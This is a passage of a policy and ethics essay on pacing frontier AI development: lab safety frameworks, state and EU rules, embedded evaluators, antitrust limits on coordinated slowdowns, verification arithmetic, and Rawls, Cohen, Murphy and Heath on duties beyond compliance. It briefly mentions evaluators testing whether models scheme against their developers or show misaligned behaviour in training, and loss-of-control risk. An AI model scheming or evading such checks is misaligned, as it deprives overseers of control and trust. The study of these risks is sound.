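- Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers that nobody had yet identified.
- All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often relied on words like "severe" without giving a way to measure it.
- For loss of control, companies usually described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use.
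- Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a post similar to a dedicated executive risk officer.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. They also depend on the assessors' judgement and on a demanding comparison with much older industries. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34% score does not apply to the current version.

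The vagueness matters more now that laws refer to these documents. In California, a company that writes "we will pause if the model passes this test" can be fined if it carries on, while one that writes "we may consider pausing" has promised almost nothing it could be fined for breaking. By making frameworks enforceable, the law therefore gives companies a reason to write weaker ones. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

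New York's requirement to describe the framework "in detail" may help a little. The European approach should help more, because the Code specifies what a framework must cover and the AI Office can challenge a company that has done too little.

### What happens to the effect on rivals

The California and New York rules limit the assessment of global consequences to a few severe harms from a developer's own models. The European list of harms is much longer, but it also covers only harms that a model might cause. None of the four rules explicitly requires a developer to estimate how its decisions will speed up or slow down its rivals.

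Competitors' conduct still matters indirectly under both state laws. Large developers must describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", so a company has to know something about what its competitors do. More importantly, a company can make its own framework depend on competitors' safeguards. Neither law forbids a clause that allows weaker safeguards when a rival has none, and both require the company to publish that clause and follow it. Under the legal definition, a company cannot excuse dangerous information by pointing to a rival's chatbot, but the chatbot may still help it justify weaker safeguards.

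Leaving out a release's effect on rivals' pace is less serious if the rules cover every developer and contain firm limits. Suppose a company's release adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and leads two rivals to cut short their testing, each adding another 0.2 points. The first company's assessment includes the 0.1 points but misses the other 0.4. But each rival also has to assess its own model. If the law capped the added risk from each model at 0.1 points, both rivals would have to finish their tests, and nobody would need to establish why they had hurried.

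The existing American laws have no such limit. A hurried rival can publish a looser framework and a justification for the change within 30 days, then comply with the new version. All three companies would obey the law while the total risk rose by half a point. Somebody therefore needs to monitor the combined effect, but neither state has assigned anyone to do it. California officials will review their law's definitions every year, and officials in both California and New York will publish anonymised summaries of incidents. Those summaries will show some of what went wrong, but not whether one company's release made another hurry.

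OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 proposal for federal legislation, would give more of this work to the US government. OpenAI points out that the government has classified intelligence, experts in defence against weapons of mass destruction and the ability to coordinate with other countries, none of which a private company can replicate. A government that knows how far foreign developers have got can judge the downsides of a delay better than any one company can, though it would still have to guess how those developers would respond.

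### Amodei's five principles

In November 2026 Amodei proposed that American legislation include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a limit on the overall pace of frontier AI development. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, and it is "full" when they no longer need human researchers.

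Existing risk assessment requirements mostly concern models that companies release or already use internally. Amodei would also require an assessment when training starts. The company can then only predict what the model will be able to do, and the prediction may be poor, but making it early gives the company a chance to improve its security before there is a trained model to steal.

Testing and auditing would take some judgement away from developers, but how much depends on who chooses the tests and the passing scores. If legislators or a regulator chose them, a developer would no longer decide how much evidence was enough. If the developer chose them and the auditor only confirmed the results, the law would have the same weakness as the Accord.

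Embedded evaluators are outsiders with the kind of access that employees have. The company would still make the decision, but the evaluators would make it harder to reach a convenient answer without anyone outside seeing.

Under the speed limit, a developer would no longer have to make the much harder judgement of whether to hold back from automating its research while competitors went ahead, because the law would hold them all back. But a badly chosen measure could require a different judgement. A company could obey a fixed wait, like Anthropic's 14 days, by counting the days, but to obey a limit on how much AI may speed up research, it would have to make the same difficult estimate that Anthropic makes for its own threshold.

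A limit on the overall pace of development would leave developers the least to assess. If every American frontier company had to slow down together, none of them would need to predict whether the others would copy its delay. Legislators would have to decide how much delay was worth having and how much of the lead over China to risk for it. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to restrain Chinese developers and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills on export controls and chip security to help restrain those developers. If he is wrong about the size of the lead, every company covered by the law would be slowing down because of the same mistake.

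Amodei wants the federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas. A state could then correct a federal limit that proved too weak. A developer might also have to assess the same model against several definitions of danger, as it already does when it releases a model in both California and Europe.

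## How developers can agree on limits and check them

A developer can rely on a shared limit without predicting what its rivals will do only if four conditions hold. Suppose several companies adopted Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research into stronger ones. They would need a common definition of a new model, or a company could avoid the wait by calling each model an update of the last. They would need a way to check whether the others were waiting, which is difficult because this research happens in private. They would need to know what would happen to a company that did not wait. And the limit would have to cover every developer close enough to the frontier to gain from ignoring it.

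Numerical limits need careful definitions too. In November 2026 OpenAI released figures for its models' perplexity over time (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure usually means a more capable model. Companies could agree not to go below a certain level, but the figure depends on which text they use and how the model divides it into pieces. To compare results, they would need a common test on text that none of their models had seen in training.

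### When keeping to a limit pays

Suppose two companies each earn 10 units of profit a quarter while both keep to a limit. If one secretly breaks the limit, it earns 16 a quarter until the other finds out. The agreement then collapses for good, and each earns 6 a quarter. Both value profit a quarter from now at 90% of the same profit today, partly because the race may be over by then.

Keeping to the limit is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100. If the other company always detects a breach within the quarter, breaking the limit is worth 16 now and 6 in every later quarter, or 16 + 54 = 70, so complying is better.

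If the other company has only a probability *q* of finding out each quarter, the value *V* of breaking the limit is

$$V = 16 + 0.9\,[\,60q + (1-q)V\,], \quad\text{so}\quad V = \frac{16 + 54q}{0.1 + 0.9q}$$

where 60 is the value of earning 6 a quarter indefinitely.

| Chance of detection each quarter | Value of breaking the limit | Value of keeping it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 70 | 100 |
| 50% | 78 | 100 |
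| 25% | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 113 | 100 |
| 0% | 160 | 100 |

Breaking the limit benefits a developer when the chance of detection is below one in six. Inspectors can therefore deter breaches even if they miss most of them in any one quarter.

That is encouraging, but it holds only if both companies place enough value on future profits. If they valued next quarter's profit at only 50% of today's, because they expected someone to win the race within months, keeping to the limit would be worth 20 and breaking it 22, even with certain detection. Certain detection would also fail to deter a company if one quarter of secret work were worth more than 46, for example because it gave the company a lead nobody could close.

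Ending the agreement for good is a crude punishment, because it exposes the public to a race and a false alarm has the same result as a real breach. If inspectors caught every breach, two quarters of racing followed by a return to the limit would be enough to deter cheating. The cheat would lose 4 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 6.84, which is more than the 6 it gained. A false alarm would then suspend the limit for six months instead of ending the agreement.

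### "We will if they do"

The simplest route is a conditional promise, in which a company agrees to accept a limit if its rivals do. This needs no contract and carries little risk for the company. But if every company waits for the others to act, nobody starts. Companies can avoid this by making their promises depend on who has signed by a certain date instead of who has already acted.

Suppose company A will adopt a limit on 1 March if at least one other company has signed by then, while B and C each require two others. If all three sign, every condition is met and the limit takes effect. But if C requires three partners and no fourth company is interested, C stays out. B then has only one partner and drops out too, leaving A alone. An independent body could collect the conditions privately and announce the largest group that satisfies them all, so companies would not have to guess one another's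 terms.

Each company would still have to find out whether the others were keeping their word and whether the condition had been met. Anthropic's commitments that depend on its competitors already have this problem, and OpenAI's charter is vaguer. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to artificial general intelligence before it did. The charter does not define such a project or how close it must be, as Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, so nobody could tell whether OpenAI had broken this promise.

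Companies also have to be careful how they make such offers. The chief executive of Valassis, a printer of newspaper advertising inserts, used a call with investors to offer its main rival an end to a price war. The rival did not accept, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) still acted against Valassis in 2006. An offer to slow down for safety differs from one about prices, but a company's lawyers would see the similarity.

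### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published a plan in three steps, which he says companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team of outsiders continuing access like an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
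3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment about pace. They can learn things that no rival knows, such as how a company divides its computing power, when its staff started using a new model and which warnings its managers ignored. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see the evidence and publish their conclusions, for example that a company is keeping to an agreed limit on computing power for capabilities research.

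The plan quickly won support. The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, Constantin (2026) reported the same day in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Elon Musk also responded favourably. Google, which owns Google DeepMind, signed the White House Accord later that month and so accepted outside auditing or evaluation.

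Two companies have since let evaluators in, on different terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | Six people from METR; SecureBio and Accenture also work as evaluators | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Comparable to an employee's, with company equipment and workspace | Whatever each agreed assessment needs |
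| Publication | No veto over METR's conclusions, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's earlier review of its risk report. It gave up that important power here, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but kept the right to redact, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

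Altman promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot programme as much more restrictive. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and the pilot itself, but says the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment.

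Nobody had defined employee-like access when Altman promised it. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. If companies can match a promise about access with something weaker, they could do the same with a promise about speed.

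Apollo's terms allow it to say when OpenAI declines to confirm something and to explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights, and they would be useful in any future agreement. Companies that agreed to the same limit could go further and treat an unexplained refusal as a breach, so that they would gain nothing by hiding evidence.

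The evaluators' independence is more doubtful. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The objection about authority is the most serious. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot revoke its supervisors' authority.

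Legal authority does not guarantee action either. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank found that its supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Evaluators can show that a company has broken a limit, but someone else has to be ready to respond. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may have little effect if companies don't give the findings much weight in their decisions.

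So far, the evaluators' published tasks at OpenAI concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR, for example, is looking for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A rival could learn from this work whether OpenAI is being careful, but not how fast it is moving. To check a limit on pace, evaluators would need agreements that include that task and use the same measure at every company. METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is well placed to compare them, but it would have to avoid revealing either company's plans to the other.

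### What competition law allows

An industry agreement could supply the common definition, the evaluators and the penalties. The obstacle is the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, which bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal, whatever their benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

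Felstead thinks companies can probably test each other's models, share reports of incidents and build models together for safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Exchanging release dates or pricing plans is riskier, and agreeing on a minimum price could be illegal even if the purpose were to pay for safety research.

A joint slowdown looks most like a restriction of output. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails tests for dangerous abilities and the others then pause work on similar models. His view of the legal risk depends on how they arrange it:

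| How the pause comes about | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides independently, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| The companies sign a contract to pause when anyone's model fails | Considerable, because a court could treat it as a restriction of output |
| Each company has its own contract with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any of them | Uncertain; independent and objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason |
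| A law requires them to pause | None, because obeying the law is not a violation |

An agreement to pause AI development might be illegal even under antitrust law's rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that the ban protected the public from unsafe work. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful and said that such arguments belonged before Congress. Companies that agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

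The federal government, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a pause cost customers a billion dollars, the companies could owe three billion. Felstead suspects this uncertainty deters even collaboration that would turn out to be lawful.

He suggests that Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which applies the rule of reason to registered research ventures and can limit damages to actual losses. The act does not cover restrictions on output, so he would add a narrow exception for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to specific dangers. Congress could also exempt the sharing of information about AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.

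Regulators could act faster than Congress. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024, and Felstead would like new ones with a safe harbour for AI safety. A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. But the department can decline to answer or change its mind later, and neither its reply nor new guidelines would stop a private lawsuit.

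Amodei now wants an American antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate. Constantin points out that companies have nobody to ask for a waiver in Europe, and that an American one would not protect them there. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for a waiver a ruse and describe how companies could hold safety talks until the US government takes the lead.

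It is reasonable to be suspicious of companies that ask for permission to slow down when they would keep their lead. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. Even if Amodei is sincere, a joint limit could protect the leaders from newer companies and keep prices high. This risk is much greater with an exemption for limits on speed than with one for warning one another about dangers, where it is small. A public body should therefore approve each limit on speed, set an end date and hear from smaller developers and customers. Felstead mentions an existing law that might serve, a section of the Defense Production Act that lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence.

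### What a national rule adds

A national rule avoids the problem with competition law and binds companies that would have refused to sign an agreement. Officials can punish a breach with a fine, so rivals do not have to race in response. The rule could also give evaluators a legal right of entry. Developers would need to know only whether the rule applied to them and whether officials enforced it.

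The officials would need much more information, because they would have to define the limit, compare evaluators' findings from several companies and notice new developers before those developers reached the frontier. If they enforced the rule badly, honest companies would be worse off than under an agreement they could leave. Even a well-enforced national rule would not apply to developers abroad.

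### Bringing in China

Amodei would start with agreements among democracies. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so he supports both talks with China and continued export controls on chips. The strongest argument for this order is that a small group of countries with open courts and similar laws can check one another now, while an agreement with China that nobody could verify would restrain only the parties that chose to comply. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it.

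If Lifland is right that the necessary slowdown would last longer than the American lead, democracies that agree only among themselves will eventually have to choose between speeding up again and letting China overtake them. He thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if negotiation failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and even then he would go as slowly as possible without losing to China.

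The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, makes a different argument for wider membership. It proposes designing verification through the UN General Assembly, with a central role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks. A body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The most exposed countries have a strong claim to be heard, but a process open to every government could easily take longer than developing the next few generations of models.

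In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not limit either side's AI development or give either side a way to check the other's.

Embedded evaluators would be much harder to arrange across this border. Each government would suspect the other's evaluators of spying, with some reason, because access like an employee's would help them steal model weights. Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles. But inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build them, whereas someone checking AI research may learn what the other side wants to hide.

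Governments could begin with chips and data centres, which are relatively easy to find. Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With 100,000 chips, a run of that size would take 29 days. A country that could hide only 10,000 chips would need about nine and a half months, which would give inspectors more time to find them. But if training became three times as efficient, the country could train an equally capable model in just over three months, so the treaty's limit would have to fall as methods improved.

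In the earlier example, inspectors with a one in six chance of success each quarter were enough to deter a company that cared about future profits. But they would have only about a 42% chance of finding the nine-month run before it finished. If the finished model gave its owner a lead that nobody could close, finding the chips afterwards would be no use. To have a 90% chance of finding them in time, inspectors would need about a 54% chance of success each quarter.

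Reducing the number of hidden chips would also help. With 5,000 chips instead of 10,000, the run would take 19 months, and even the weaker inspectors would have about a two in three chance of finding it. This is a good argument for Amodei's combination of talks and export controls. But China would have to accept inspections from the countries restricting its chip supply, and it might reasonably ask for more chips in return.

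## Whether following the rules is morally enough

Even if a developer obeyed every law and agreement that applied to it, critics could still say that it ought to have done more. Rawls gave the best-known argument that people who follow fair rules have usually done enough. He was writing about income and opportunity, so his argument needs some adjustment to apply to dangerous technology.

### The moral division of labour

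Rawls (1978), in *The Basic Structure as Subject*, argues that principles of justice apply first to a society's main institutions, such as its constitution, its property law and the organisation of its economy. He calls these the basic structure. The argument has four steps:

1. Fair agreements can add up to an unfair result. People may start from a just position and make only honest, voluntary deals, yet wealth can collect in a few families over several generations. Everyone else then has to accept whatever terms those families offer, though nobody has cheated.
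2. Individuals could prevent this only by following rules that demand far too much information. To keep inheritance fair, for example, parents would have to adjust what they left their children to the combined effect of everybody's bequests on the next generation.
3. Rules for individuals have to be simple enough for people to follow with the knowledge they normally have.
4. Institutions should therefore correct the totals, for instance by taxing inheritance. Individuals can then keep their contracts, pay their taxes and otherwise pursue their own aims.

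Philosophers call this the moral division of labour. Rawls compares it to professional basketball, where the weakest teams get first choice of new players each year. The draft keeps the league balanced, so during the season every team can simply try to win.

In AI, too, each sale of chips may be honest, but if three companies end up with most of the world's supply, no newcomer can bargain with them on equal terms. Risk can also build up when every release adds a little to it. In both cases, Rawls would want an institution to monitor the combined effect rather than expect each buyer or developer to correct it alone.

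### When the individual is a company

Rawls puts companies on the same side of the division as families. Norman (2015), in *Rawls on Markets and Corporate Governance*, thinks Rawls's followers should pay more attention to large firms, which compete in markets that inevitably fail in some ways and affect political culture and regulation. He points out that only about 5% of Rawls's two main books on justice deals directly with markets and firms.

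A frontier developer's decision can change the risk to everyone, whereas one family's bequest has almost no effect on a country's distribution of wealth. The developer also knows things that no legislator does, such as what its unreleased models can do. It still cannot forecast how rivals and governments will react, so Rawls's point about information remains a good reason not to demand that it work out all the global consequences of its decisions. His point does little to justify a company's failure to investigate its own models.

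Developers also influence the rules meant to correct the combined effects of their decisions. They advise and lobby legislators, supply much of the evidence legislators use, and in California write the safety frameworks that the state then enforces. A developer that had helped to weaken a rule could hardly defend the results by saying that it had followed the rule.

Gabriel (2022) goes further in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that AI now helps to shape the basic structure itself. Courts use algorithms to assess whether to release prisoners, banks to decide who gets a loan, and governments to decide who gets welfare. An organisation cannot justify using AI in such settings by appealing to its private goals. It has to give reasons that people with different moral beliefs could accept, and those who develop and deploy the systems have a duty to test them beforehand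 and explain their performance in plain language. The argument applies most clearly to systems with a public function, but a general-purpose model acquires one whenever a court or welfare office adopts it, sometimes without its developer's knowledge.

National borders cause another difficulty, because Rawls began by treating each society as a closed system with its own institutions. An AI accident in one country can harm people in a hundred others, and no world institution keeps track of the total risk. Developers therefore cannot assume that an institution is managing that risk while they follow the rules.

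### Two objections to the division

G. A. Cohen argues in *Where the Action Is* (1997) that justice also depends on the choices people make within the rules. Rawls allows some people to earn more than others if this benefits the worst off. Suppose a talented surgeon will work longer hours only for very high pay. The high pay then helps poor patients, but it is necessary only because the surgeon insists on it. Cohen questions whether she would insist if she really believed in Rawls's principle. He concludes that a just society needs both just laws and an egalitarian ethos, a shared attitude that guides people's everyday choices.

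Cohen adds a dilemma about what belongs to the basic structure. If it includes only institutions that the law enforces, the limit looks arbitrary, because Rawls focused on institutions for their profound effects on people's lives, and customs and family habits have such effects too. If it includes everything with such effects, it includes much personal behaviour.

AI companies resemble Cohen's surgeon when they say that competition forces them to hurry. This may be true of each company individually, but the competition consists of the companies' own decisions, so as a group they create the pressure that each one cites.

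Some defenders of Rawls reply that his principle is about mutual benefit, so it does not require talented people to work for others without benefiting themselves. They add that ordinary citizens need no special ethos because their personal choices cannot change whether the basic structure is just. This second argument is much weaker for a company whose choices can change the risk to millions of people.

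The philosopher Andrew Williams made a different reply in *Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity* (1998). He thinks that a requirement of justice has to be public, meaning that people can tell whether others are meeting it. Nobody can easily tell whether the surgeon would have worked as hard for less pay, or whether a developer sincerely weighed the interests of humanity before a release. An inspector can, however, check whether the developer waited 14 days. Williams's reply is a good reason to prefer rules that others can check, but it doesn't show that a company may ignore a danger that only it can see.

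In *Two Concepts Of The Basic Structure, And Their Relevance To Global Justice*, Ronzoni answers Cohen by distinguishing two ideas of a just basic structure. On the first, the structure is a fixed set of institutions, and it is just if those institutions endorse the right principles. On the second, it is just only if the institutions realise those principles as well as they can. The second idea therefore requires institutions to change if everyone obeys the law but the result is still unjust and better institutions could improve it. A developer that obeyed California's law while the total risk kept rising could not treat its compliance as proof that the law was good enough.

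Liam Murphy's *Institutions and the Demands of Justice* (1998) presents a more radical challenge, denying that institutions and people answer to different fundamental principles. If just institutions matter because they make people's lives go better, then individuals should care about that goal too. Institutions are usually, but not always, the best way to reach it. A rich person who could relieve more suffering by giving money away than by campaigning for a better tax law should not have to campaign. By the same reasoning, a developer that could prevent more harm by fixing its own model than by lobbying for a testing law should fix the model first.

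One reply is that people need room for their own lives, which the division of labour protects. A citizen who pays her taxes can bring up her children without asking at every turn whether the money would do more good elsewhere. This is a strong reply for individuals, but a company has no life of its own. Its employees and shareholders do, and they would be hurt by a duty that ruined the company, but they can usually bear a delayed product.

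Murphy's view also leaves plenty of room for rules. Developers that each pursue the common good by their own judgement can produce a bad joint result, as Regan's two button-pushers do. Someone who cares only about the goal therefore has good reason to want a rule that prevents this. In practice, Murphy and Rawls disagree most when institutions are failing.

### What companies owe beyond the law

The economist Milton Friedman argued in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970) that an executive works for a company's owners and should make as much money for them as possible while obeying the law and ethical custom, without deception or fraud. In his view, an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than this duty requires is in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to spend the proceeds, though no voter chose him to do either. Friedman also doubted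 that executives would know how to spend the money well. For example, he questioned whether an executive who wanted to help fight inflation would know which of his actions would do so.

Friedman would allow a developer to delay a model if this protected its long-term profits, for example by preventing an expensive accident. He would object if the delay only sacrificed profit, unless the owners had agreed to such sacrifices. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purposes include a stated public benefit as well as profit, so its investors have had notice that it may make some sacrifices. A conventional company would find it harder to answer his objection.

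The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath starts from the same respect for markets in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) but reaches a more demanding conclusion. Society lets companies compete for profit because competition usually gives people better and cheaper products. When a company profits from a market failure, such as pollution it does not pay for or a defect its customers cannot detect, the public gets no such benefit, so this justification no longer applies. As Norman explains, Heath argues that where regulation cannot correct a market failure, the case for markets itself supports ethical duties beyond obeying the law.

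On this view, a developer should not save money by skipping tests, even optional ones, when outsiders would bear the resulting risk. It also should not exploit customers' ignorance of its models' faults or oppose regulation designed to correct these problems. These duties require much less information than estimating worldwide effects, because the company only has to ask whether its profit comes from a better product or from shifting harm, risk or expense to others.

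But a company that behaves well in a badly regulated market can sometimes make the result worse. Heath himself relies on a theorem by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. If a market cannot meet one of the conditions for perfect competition, meeting as many of the others as possible will not necessarily bring it closer to the best result. For example, suppose that two developers have 10 million customers each. The careful developer's model does outsiders $2 of harm per customer each year, and the careless one's does $4, for a total of $60 million. The careful company adds a safeguard that halves its own harm but makes its model slower, and 4 million of its customers move to the careless company. The total is then

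$$6 \times 1 + 14 \times 4 = 62\ \text{million dollars}$$

so the safeguard has increased the harm. It would have reduced it if fewer than about 3.3 million customers had left. A developer that follows Heath therefore has to watch where its customers go, and it may do more good by pressing for a law that also binds its competitor.

### When adequate rules do not exist

Rawls developed his theory mainly for a society where everyone complies with just institutions. In *Making Sense of Full Compliance*, Moen (2022) defends this assumption as a way to model what is fair. He thinks critics are right to object when Rawls and others expect the model to guide real politics, because building institutions to match it could have bad results and might even undermine fairness. For instance, a speed limit on AI development that was designed on the assumption that every developer would obey it might let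 one that ignored it take the lead.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), first published in 1971, Rawls describes a duty that applies even before just institutions exist, which he calls the natural duty of justice. It binds people whether or not they have promised anything. They must support and comply with just institutions that apply to them, and help create such institutions where there are none, as long as this does not burden them too much.

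A developer that took this duty seriously would share evidence with legislators, support adequate rules even when they were inconvenient, and stop lobbying against them. It would have to delay alone only if the delay helped to bring such rules about without unreasonable sacrifice. Rawls had individuals in mind when he limited the sacrifice this duty requires, and a company that can spend billions of dollars on computing power can do much more than an individual can.

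Murphy sets a more precise limit in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He argues that a duty to help others should not require more of anyone than it would if everyone did their share. If ten people should each give $100 towards a rescue and five refuse, the other five need not give $200 each.

Because of this limit, Murphy's principle could require a company to delay for less time when its rivals refuse to delay, though it would still require some delay. Suppose three companies ought to delay for six weeks each. If all of them do, each loses only $200 million, because customers have nowhere better to go. A company that delays for six weeks alone loses $600 million, because some customers leave for good. Its fair share is the $200 million it would lose if all three delayed. If its loss grows evenly over time, it reaches that amount after two weeks.

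However, Murphy's limit applies to duties to help, while much of what a developer owes is a duty not to harm. If two factories refuse to stop poisoning a river, a third can't justify poisoning it by saying it has already borne its fair share of the burden. Anthropic's six-week delay involves both duties. Securing the next model before training it protects people from Anthropic's own conduct, so rivals' refusal to do the same doesn't excuse skipping it. Slowing the whole industry is closer to a shared project, where limiting each company's sacrifice makes more sense.

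The environmental philosophers Baylor Johnson and Marion Hourdequin disagree about whether anyone has a duty to use less of a shared resource when others do not. In *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (2003), Johnson considers people who are depleting such a resource, for example a fishery. If one of them catches fewer fish, the others may catch the rest, and the fishery collapses anyway. Johnson concludes that people have no duty to make this futile sacrifice, but that they do have a duty to work for a collective agreement that would save the fishery, and to keep to it once it exists.

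Hourdequin replies in *Climate, Collective Action and Individual Ethical Obligations* (2010) that people should also reduce their own emissions. Part of her reason is integrity, because someone who campaigns for lower emissions but makes no effort to lower their own acts against their own commitments. She also draws on Confucian philosophy, which treats people as members of relationships rather than isolated decision-makers. One person's actions affect what others think is normal and possible.

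Johnson would tell a developer to work for legislation and agreements, and to delay alone only if doing so helped bring them about. The estimate that Anthropic's wait postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days gives his view some support. But his argument is strongest when each party is too small to matter, as with a single fishing boat that is unlikely to change a whole fleet's habits. The few frontier developers watch one another closely and can respond within hours, so one developer's decision may affect what the others do.

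Hourdequin's argument therefore seems stronger for developers than for most individuals. A company that asks for a speed limit while training as fast as it can gives legislators reason to doubt its sincerity. A company that holds back may also set an example, as Anthropic did with embedded evaluators. A company could respect both arguments by delaying for a fixed period and publicly inviting rivals to join before it ends. It would give up much less than in an open-ended pause, and if nobody joined, it would have learned something useful for its next attempt at an agreement.

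### Principles adopted in advance

A developer without adequate shared rules can still commit to rules of its own. R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) gives a reason for doing so that even a strict utilitarian could accept. Hare imagines an archangel with complete knowledge, superhuman speed of thought and no bias in its own favour, who could work out the best action every time. At the other extreme is a person with all the human weaknesses, who does better with simple principles. Hare places real people between the two. He thinks they should use critical thinking to choose good general principles when they have time and a clear head, then follow those principles intuitively in daily life. They should think critically again when principles conflict or a case is very unusual, but be wary of doing so under pressure, when it is easy to invent excuses.

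The value of a fixed rule depends on how biased the company's judgement would otherwise be. Suppose that of 100 proposed releases, 80 would each do 1 unit of good and 20 would each do 10 units of harm. A company that decides case by case under commercial pressure approves all the good releases and 12 of the bad ones, for a net result of −40 (80 − 120). A crude rule blocks 18 of the bad releases but also 20 of the good ones, for a net result of +40 (60 − 20). To match the rule without blocking any good releases, the company would have to catch 16 of the 20 bad ones.

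Saunders applies similar reasoning to AI companies in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years before resigning, and he draws much of his argument from the Manhattan Project. There were plausible arguments from consequences both for joining the project and for dropping the bomb on Japan. He thinks people who rely on such arguments alone will miss the ways they are misinformed or biased, and that they should instead follow principles that would limit the damage if they turned out to be wrong. He describes this approach as closer to rule consequentialism than to act consequentialism.

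One of his eight principles is that a company should impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, but benefits ten times as large might be, if the company was confident that its estimates were not wrong by a factor of ten. This margin is reasonable because errors multiply quickly in estimates of worldwide effects.

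Several of the other principles concern racing. A company should write down in advance when it would stop, keep checking how close its rivals are, and seriously try the alternatives. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb, but most of his colleagues carried on. A developer that had set its stopping conditions at the start would find it harder to invent a new reason to continue. Saunders thinks the safest default for employees who can no longer uphold their principles is to leave.

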